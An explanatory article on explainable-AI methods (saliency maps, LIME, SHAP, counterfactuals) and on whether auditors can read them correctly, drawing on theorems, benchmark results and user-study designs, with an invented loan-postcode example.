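# Whether auditors can correctly read and use explanations of AI behaviour

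## Explanations, their readers and what counts as reading them correctly

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is a text, chart or image that accompanies one of the system's outputs and is meant to show why the system produced it. People want explanations because modern machine-learning models compute their outputs from thousands to billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built tools that summarise this computation in forms a person can inspect, such as scores for the pieces of an input, heatmaps over an image, or written descriptions of what some internal part of a model responds to. This field is called explainable AI or interpretability. Its intended users include auditors, who are people, teams or AI agents whose job is to check how an AI system behaves and why.

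In an invented case, a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.55. An auditor has to find out whether the model relies on postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity or class. If it does, postcode is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that a model relies on though it has no proper bearing on the task. The auditor did not build the model and cannot follow its arithmetic. For each refused applicant, she gets a bar chart with a longer bar for income and a shorter one for postcode. She has to sign the conclusions she draws about the model from these charts. A wrong finding can enter the audit file because a chart misdescribes the model or because she misreads an accurate chart.

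### What the common tools compute

Her bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input for its influence on one output. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image, text or time series. Tools with very similar displays compute quite different quantities, so readers may misread both kinds of display without instructions, even though they look self-explanatory.

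*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the simplest saliency map. An image classifier gives each class ("dog", "cat") a score. The method takes the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel, discards the sign, keeps the largest value across the colour channels and displays the result as an image. The justification is that in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. A bright pixel therefore means that a small change there would move the score a lot. It doesn't mean that the pixel raised the score, because the method discards the sign, and it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as removing the whole dog.

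*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets every negative value to zero. For some standard networks the resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells, which the software then stretches over the photograph. Bright regions count in favour of the class, and the map leaves out evidence against it by design.

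LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It hides random parts of the input (words in a text, patches in an image), records the model's output on each altered copy and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation is the set of weights in that sum, usually limited to a handful of features. In one example close to an auditor's work, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME put much of the weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

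Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular tool SHAP on this idea. Write v(S) for the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set S, with background data filling in the rest. If F is the set of all features, the credit for feature i is

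$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the lender's model uses two features and a refused applicant has an estimated risk of 0.9. With neither feature known, the expected output is v(none) = 0.2. With one known, v(income) = 0.5 and v(postcode) = 0.4. With both, v(both) = 0.9. Two features allow two orders:

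| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Postcode first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Income gets 0.4 and postcode 0.3. Together they make 0.7, which is the difference between the starting value of 0.2 and the applicant's 0.9. The formula guarantees that the amounts always add up to this difference.

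The auditor now wants to know whether postcode decided this refusal. With the postcode unknown, the expected output is v(income), which is 0.5. That is below the bank's threshold of 0.55, so the applicant would get the loan. An auditor could easily subtract the postcode's bar of 0.3 from the output of 0.9, get 0.6, and wrongly conclude that the applicant would have been refused anyway. The subtraction fails because part of the risk estimate comes only from the combination of this income and this postcode, and the formula splits that part evenly between the two bars.

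The phrase "background data" can also mislead readers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these definitions give very different results and can credit features the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model in which a feature with a coefficient of zero receives as much credit as a correlated feature that the model does use. Similarly, an explanation of a lender's model could show a bar for postcode even if the model ignores postcode, because postcode is correlated with income.

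Even the sign of a feature's Shapley value can depend on the other people in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂², with independent features, and a person whose x₂ is 4. If other people's x₂ values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the Shapley value of x₂ works out to −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12. The model is the same in both cases, and a small increase in the person's x₂ lowers the score by the same amount.

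### Faithful, plausible, perceptible

Plausibility and faithfulness are established terms for the quality of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with such an explanation and believes it describes the model's reasoning.

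Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Users doing better with an explanation than without one doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but they would know nothing about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. There is no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the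 model.

Plausibility is a poor goal for explanations that auditors will use. Evaluators often score it by checking whether a heatmap highlights the right part of the image, a practice that *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) criticises. If a model relies on a spurious feature, its heatmap should look odd, and a tool tuned to produce sensible-looking maps will tend to hide this. Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that tests based on user approval can reward an explanation for matching a reader's mistaken expectations at the expense of accuracy.

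Auditors need a third property, perceptibility, for which the literature has no settled name. Perceptibility is how far trained readers form true beliefs about the model, and no false ones, from an explanation. An assessor can judge faithfulness without a reader, and plausibility without knowing anything about the model. Judging perceptibility requires the explanation, the reader and the facts about the model, because it means comparing what the reader ends up believing with what is true. Some official and academic schemes come close to this property by listing two separate requirements. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that an explanation be "meaningful" to its intended recipient and, separately, accurate. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, likewise list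 understandability to auditors and veracity as different dimensions.

Readers' feeling that they have understood an explanation is weak evidence that they have read it correctly. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 adults to judge an algorithm's credit decisions. Those who saw more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but, on average, judged its decisions less well.

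The beliefs in question are about the model, but readers often slip into drawing conclusions about the world. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, mention a saliency map on a cancer scan that highlights the name of the hospital. The map correctly shows what the model uses, even though the model is wrong about cancer. An auditor who concludes that the model reads the hospital name has read the map correctly, but one who concludes that hospitals cause cancer has not. Researchers make this mistake too. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, 56 of which had appeared in leading journals. They found that about 42.5% of the 181 treated the output as evidence about the underlying data, for instance about what drives customers away.

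### Four cases, and what falls outside them

Any single thing that an explanation conveys about a model is true or false, and the reader believes it or doesn't. In the lender's case the combinations look like this:

| | The auditor believes it | The auditor does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | The chart has a postcode bar, the model does use postcode, and she reports it. | The same correct bar, but she puts it down to noise and clears the model. |
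| **False of the model** | A doctored chart has no postcode bar, and she clears a model that uses postcode. | She changes postcodes in some test applications, sees decisions flip and rejects the doctored chart. |

A test of how well auditors read charts has to include both true and false ones. Otherwise, an auditor could get a perfect score on true charts by believing every chart, or on false charts by believing none.

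It seems natural to expect a good explanation to reveal true information and hide false information. Hiding false information can mean either that a correct explanation does not suggest false conclusions or that readers do not believe false content in an explanation. These two meanings call for different remedies.

The table does not include false conclusions drawn from a correct explanation, because the reader adds them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank explains that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. Suppose this is true of the model. The applicant plans to save for two years and apply again, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice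 will still hold when she is 34 and earns a bit more. Both assumptions may be sound if the model is simple, but either can fail if its decision boundary is jagged, and she cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank has.

People draw inferences from an explanation that go beyond its literal content. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, urges designers to consider what those inferences could be, both right and wrong. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that readers are often tempted to interpret explanations as causal, although most are not.

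People can misread even an explanation that counts as faithful. A companion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers count the highlight as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. A reader will assume that the meaning of the words drove the decision. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions it highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the highlighted positions with the words removed. On a news-sorting task where guessing scores 25, it scored between 35 and 42, depending on the system. They note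 that the predictors may not have used the pattern, but nothing guaranteed that they ignored it.

Better wording or better training can help with false conclusions of this kind, but neither does much against false content. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that an unfaithful but plausible explanation can lead a user to believe in a rationale the model does not follow. A careful reader may be misled as easily as a careless one, because nothing in the chart shows that it is false. The false content may even be deliberate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who does not trust the provider and can only collect decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. Their results suggest that, for complex models with many input features, such an auditor may be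 unable to rule out that the explanations are made up. To guard against false content, a reader therefore needs some evidence besides the explanation, such as how the model's decisions change when the reader swaps postcodes.

A third way an explanation can go wrong is by omitting something true. The Shapley chart above leaves out the interaction between income and postcode. Suppose another bank's model has v(income) = 0.6 and v(postcode) = 0.5, with the other two values as before. Its bars are also 0.4 and 0.3, so the charts are identical. But this bank would still refuse the applicant if her postcode were unknown, because her score would be 0.6. Postcode therefore decided the case at the first bank but not at the second, and a reader can't tell this from the chart. Grad-CAM omits evidence against a class, and LIME omits whatever falls below its cut-off.

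How much an omission matters depends on the reader's task. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant, who needs every listed feature to be one that changes the outcome, with a scientist looking for leads, who can weed out false entries and so prefers them to omissions. An auditor looking for a hidden fault is more like the scientist. Omissions also create false beliefs when readers assume that the model ignores any feature not listed. They can easily take the true statement "postcode is not among the top five features" to mean "the model does not use postcode".

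### Which readers, with what training

The perceptibility of an explanation depends on who reads it, so any claim about perceptibility should state the audience and their training. An explanation can be good even if an untrained reader can't follow it, just as an X-ray can be good even if a passer-by can't find the fracture. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small network of probabilities, while a layperson would prefer a short list of weighted features. Krutský and colleagues expect auditors to handle more involved explanations than the people a decision affects, partly because auditors know some statistics. *Explainability Fact Sheets* asks developers to discuss what background knowledge an explanation requires.

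The statement should also include the reader's question. *Explanation for Whom?* observes that a developer and a regulator can both read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it has explained anything. According to Gilpin and colleagues, engineers want details they can use for debugging, while auditors and regulators want comparisons across many cases and a trail of the human and algorithmic decisions behind an outcome. A chart for one applicant may be enough for the engineer without answering the auditor's question about the lender's policy.

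There is a serious objection to making correct reading relative to the reader. Suppose a dozen compliance officers read the Shapley chart and most of them do the subtraction that gives 0.6. The vendor replies that they lacked proper training. They take a course, some still subtract, and the vendor gives the same reply. The vendor is now using "properly trained" to mean "reads the chart correctly", so no result could count against the tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it, and claims about readers should meet the same standard.

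I think the objection succeeds against any claim of perceptibility that leaves the training open, but not against one that specifies beforehand who the readers are, what they study and for how long, what they must pass before the test begins, and which wrong beliefs will count as failures. The training must also cover only the tool in general. If it includes facts about the model under audit, readers can answer correctly from the training without getting anything from the explanation. This logical requirement is separate from what training real auditors receive and what the law requires of them.

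Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation listing the conclusions it supports and those it doesn't. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. It adds that the advice holds for larger savings too, provided she does not open a checking account, and that a change of job may alter the decision. Such a card leaves the reader less to work out, but it is still necessary to find out what she believes after reading it.

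Studies that bear on perceptibility rarely use that word, and are easier to find by searching for understanding, comprehension, interpretability or simulatability. Subhash and colleagues complain that papers use the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. Simulatability, which Herman credits to the researcher Zachary Lipton, originally meant that a person could hold the whole of a model in mind at once. A related test is forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the model's output for a given input. A reader can do well on this test with a false picture of the model. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode, and richer applicants mostly live in certain postcodes. A reader who is sure that the model uses only income will predict most of its decisions correctly, but will miss its use of postcode, which is what the auditor came to check.

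## What an explanation can tell an auditor in principle

When two models produce the same chart, as the two banks' models did, no amount of training will help an auditor tell them apart by reading it. Without recruiting any readers, mathematicians can therefore work out limits on what auditors could learn, and researchers can test explanation tools on models whose workings they already know.

### One score, opposite behaviour

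Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help her, and an auditor might want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual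 one.

Suppose a model has only one feature, x, and −1, 0 and 1 are equally common in the background data. Completeness alone then requires the score at x = 1 to equal the output there minus the average output over the background data.

| Model | Output at −1, 0, 1 | Average | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 (rises) |
| 2x − x³ | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.869 (falls) |
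| \|x\| | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.1 (rises) |

The first two models get the same score, but their slopes at x = 1 are +1 and −1, so a small increase in x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third models are identical for every positive x but get different scores, because the score also depends on the model's behaviour at x = −1. Because the score is linear, adding any function of the other features to a model leaves the score for x unchanged, so the example also applies to bigger models.

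The general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the example's value, and some background data, even a single training example, lies outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that combine any behaviour the auditor might be testing for inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

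Suppose an auditor looks only at the score and then flags the model or clears it. Her sensitivity is the probability that she flags a model with the fault, and her specificity is the probability that she clears a model without it. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in question. For any complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

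The same result can be stated using a hit rate (the share of faulty models a reader flags) and a false alarm rate (the share of sound models she wrongly flags). The hit rate she can guarantee is never higher than the false alarm rate she has to risk. Tossing a coin does equally well, with 50% for both. The proof uses a faulty model and a sound one with the same score, as in the first two rows of the table. Any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike.

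Scores may be more reliable on real models than in the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image-based. They then varied one feature at a time and checked whether the scores predicted how each network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

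The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. An auditor can also skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly on edited inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so testing postcode alone takes far fewer.

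The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness, linearity or both, though being outside the theorem does not make a method informative. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its own method for language models has neither property. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing and their sum has no meaning.

### What the auditor knows about the type of model

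*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and anchors. A counterfactual is the closest input that would get a different decision. An anchor is a rule such as "income below $30,000 and debt above $10,000", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision as the applicant.

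Their definition of "informative" starts with what the reader knows already, namely the type of model and its output for one applicant. Draw some other applicants at random and list every pattern of decisions that a model of this type could still give them. The explanation is informative if, for some such samples, it rules out at least one pattern. This is a low bar, but common methods fail it when the type of model is broad:

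| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with low gradients and curvature |
| Counterfactual | All differentiable functions | Functions with a cap on how fast the output changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Shallow decision trees |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth | Shallow decision trees |

The gradient is the easiest example. A smooth function can have any slope at one point and then bend to reach any values at a few other points, so the slope alone rules out no values there. If the auditor also knows that the function bends only gently, the slope limits what the model can do nearby. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not solve the problem. The auditor needs a separate fact about the model, such as the depth of the tree, which a provider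 could state on an explanation card.

Correct conclusions about one model may not hold for its successor either. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. A lender who retrains this model from different random starting points can get equally good models that rank the two features in opposite orders. So no method that ranks every pair of features can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

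One remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. An auditor who certifies a single fixed model can ignore the problem, but if she certifies a lender's practice, a finding that "income matters more than debt" may no longer hold the next time the lender retrains its model.

### Explanations as answers to queries

Explanations can still help auditors despite these limits. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures how much work they can save. A data scientist holds a confidential model, and the auditor knows its type but not its parameters. She submits an input, receives the decision and an explanation, and chooses the next input, until she can say whether the model is sensitive to a given feature. It is sensitive if two inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions.

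Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of this kind. If one pair in a thousand gets different decisions, she needs to test about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

An auditor can tell from a single counterfactual whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature. Suppose a lender computes 3 × debt + 4 × postcode score and refuses anyone above 25. An applicant with a debt of 10 and a postcode score of 5 gets 50 and is refused. The counterfactual is the closest point that the lender would accept, which has a debt of 7 and a postcode score of 1 and gets exactly 25. The two changes, 3 and 4, are in the same proportion as the model's weights, because the shortest route to a straight boundary runs at right angles to it. If the weight on postcode were zero, the postcode score would be the same in the counterfactual, so the auditor only has to check whether it changed.

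The shortcut works only with the true closest point. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools search for counterfactuals by rules of thumb and may not find it. In this example, a tool might return a debt of 1 with the postcode score still at 5. The total would be 23, so the lender would accept that applicant too, but an auditor applying the one-query rule would wrongly clear the model.

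For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If postcode is on the path, the auditor stops. If it isn't, she changes one of the answers on the path so that the next input goes down a different branch. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues found that she usually finishes much sooner. These are their averages over 1,000 runs on the deepest trees they tried:

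| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit Default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

A path through a decision tree proves that the tree tests a feature, but not that a different result would change the decision, since both branches below the test may lead to the same decision. A careful auditor would edit that feature in one input and check whether the decision changes.

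An anchor can be true and still give an auditor no information beyond the prediction. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, doubling or halving all the features of an input never changes its class, and the auditor knows this from the type of model. In the worst case, the anchor covers only such scaled copies of her input, so she learns nothing new from it. More typical anchors cover a box around the input, which gives her many labelled examples without further queries. On the Adult Income data, they let the auditor estimate the model more accurately with less than half the queries.

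An auditor needs fewer samples when a narrow question is matched to a suitable explanation of a known type of model. For a large neural network, the auditor has no equivalent of "the boundary is straight". The sample counts also hold only if the answers are honest, and a party under audit can shape what its explanations show. Checking an anchor can take more samples than testing random pairs, so Yadav and colleagues advise auditors who expect dishonesty not to use anchors.

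### What the reader has to know already

Whether postcode changes the lender's decisions is a fact about the model, but calling postcode a spurious feature also depends on what a lender may properly consider, which cannot be determined by examining the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make this argument formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.

A reader might want to understand three things: how the model decides, what the right answers are, and where the model is wrong. Current tools compute an explanation from the model alone, so for a given input and model, the explanation is statistically independent of the right answer. Two theorems follow for readers with no prior intuitions about the task. An explanation can help these readers predict an output they have not seen. Once they have seen the output, the explanation cannot further improve their understanding of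 the right answer or of whether the model has made a mistake.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A tool highlights "basketball" in a text that the model labelled sport. The alien learns that the model links that string of characters with the label, but he can't judge whether the link makes sense, so his best course is to copy the model every time. A person who knows what basketball is can notice when a highlighted word has nothing to do with sport, and suspect an error.

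The argument assumes that the model's output is already its best guess, so the explanation cannot carry better information about the answer than the output does. It also describes the most a fully rational reader could learn about a single decision, and real readers may learn less.

Prior intuitions can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word does help to identify fakes in this dataset, though most readers would call it a spurious feature. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews, which were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. An auditor who knew how the researchers had gathered the reviews could work this out, and could also see that the pattern might fail elsewhere.

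An auditor therefore has to know what the tool computes to read a postcode bar correctly. To report the bar as a fault, she also has to know that postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and how the law treats this. A test that gives readers only the first kind of knowledge can measure whether they understand the model, but it can't fairly measure whether they recognise its faults.

### Checks against random models and known answers

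The proofs mostly assume that the tool computes what it is supposed to, which researchers can test automatically. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that became standard. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot be describing what the network has learned.

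Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This popular variant discards negative signals on their way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

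Later work has made the verdicts on individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, and that the original tests may have skewed some results by dropping the signs of the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a given task.

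A stricter test compares the explanation with a known right answer. Ordinary photographs do not provide one, because a network that recognises birds may be relying on the sky. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore uses artificial images, with geometric shapes drawn over pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and assumes that a network trained to name the shapes relies on the shapes. But many models can fit the same data, so *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from the data are trustworthy only for models researchers have built by hand.

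Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoid the problem in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* by using models that are sums of separate parts, so that each part's contribution is known exactly. On three real tabular datasets, SHAP was almost perfect, with errors of at most 0.003, where 0 is full agreement. LIME's errors ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. Across 2,000 artificial models, every method got worse as the number of features and the interactions between them grew. Ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than any of these models.

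*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a new attribution method and compares it with established ones on artificial tables of 20 features, 14 or 15 of which are pure noise. The figures below are the share of total attribution that each method gave to noise features. A method that spread attribution evenly across all features would give noise features 75% on the first two tasks and 70% on the third.

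| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

These figures may understate the tools' accuracy, because they judge the explanations against the formula that generated the data, while the tools explain a network trained on those data. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training examples perfectly but got only about 85% of new cases right. A network that has memorised random errors in its training labels may be using the noise features, and in that case a bar for a noise feature correctly describes the network.

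In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) derive the correct explanation from the trained model itself, by altering part of the input and recording how much the output changes. They compared nine explanation methods on silhouettes of birds, time series made from the outlines of those silhouettes, and a table with three features, and no method did well on all three. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, the best method reached 0.38 for the silhouettes and 0.52 for the time series. On the table, the plain gradient scored 0.98, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

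The gradient had an advantage on the table because the right answer there was the change in output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range, which is practically the definition of a gradient. Carmichael and Scheirer defined the right answer as a feature's whole contribution to a sum, which is close to what SHAP computes, and SHAP ranked first in their test. A benchmark score therefore shows only how well a method answers one question. An auditor needs one tool to find out whether a slightly different postcode score would change the estimated risk, and another to divide that estimate among the features.

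These results don't show how people use explanations. The proofs assume that the auditor reasons perfectly, but a real auditor may know that a positive Shapley value doesn't give the direction of a small change and still read the bar that way under time pressure. She may fail to notice that a counterfactual has altered the postcode, or may accept a map from a random network because it outlines the right object. Only tests with people can show whether auditors make these mistakes and whether they do better with methods that score higher on faithfulness.

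## How tests with human readers are designed and scored

Researchers rarely test explanation methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. The search missed any paper that ran such a test but had no such phrase in its title or abstract, so 0.7% is a minimum.

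Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to count, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample. Since 77% of these papers proposed a new method, 11% is probably the better guide to how often researchers test new methods with people.

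Some existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many used questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" A more useful test gives readers a task with a right answer.

### What readers are asked to do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a forward simulation test, in which readers predict the model's output, with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the version with film reviews, each student studied 16 reviews with their correct labels and the model's predictions. The student then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new reviews, without looking back at the first 16. Next, the student studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions for the same new reviews. The student's score was the change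 in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions.

Hase and Bansal didn't show explanations for the new reviews, because explanations can reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability.

A gain in forward simulation shows that readers learned something from the explanations that they could apply to new cases, but not that they understand the model correctly. A reader could predict most of a lender's decisions and still miss its use of postcode. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, add that people can sometimes predict a simple model by matching patterns on the page, without knowing what the model is for. A low score is also hard to interpret, because readers may have trouble remembering what they learned from the examples, as some of Hase and Bansal's students reported.

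Counterfactual simulation is closer to the auditor's question about postcode. Hase and Bansal showed students an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version, then asked what the model would predict for the edited version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this test to explanations of language models. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), readers make the edit themselves, changing one attribute so that the prediction flips, which requires knowing which feature matters and which way to move it.

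Success in this task shows that the reader knows what the output depends on near a particular input, though perhaps not elsewhere. A reader may fail because the tool doesn't provide the necessary information. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a Shapley value need not reveal how the model responds to a change, so even someone who reads it perfectly could fail. Edits generated by software can also be strange. In one of Hase and Bansal's reviews, "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events".

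Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people to choose the better of two models. One was an image classifier trained to detect trains and buses. The other was trained on mislabelled data, in which the images marked as trains or buses showed cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions, then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. They also said which one a company should install at a station if it mainly wanted to avoid false detections, or missed ones.

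General suspicion doesn't help a reader who is asked to pick the better model, because she has to choose one. But she may be able to choose correctly from the predictions alone, without knowing why the models differ. The better model may also still be unacceptable, and an auditor often has only one model to examine.

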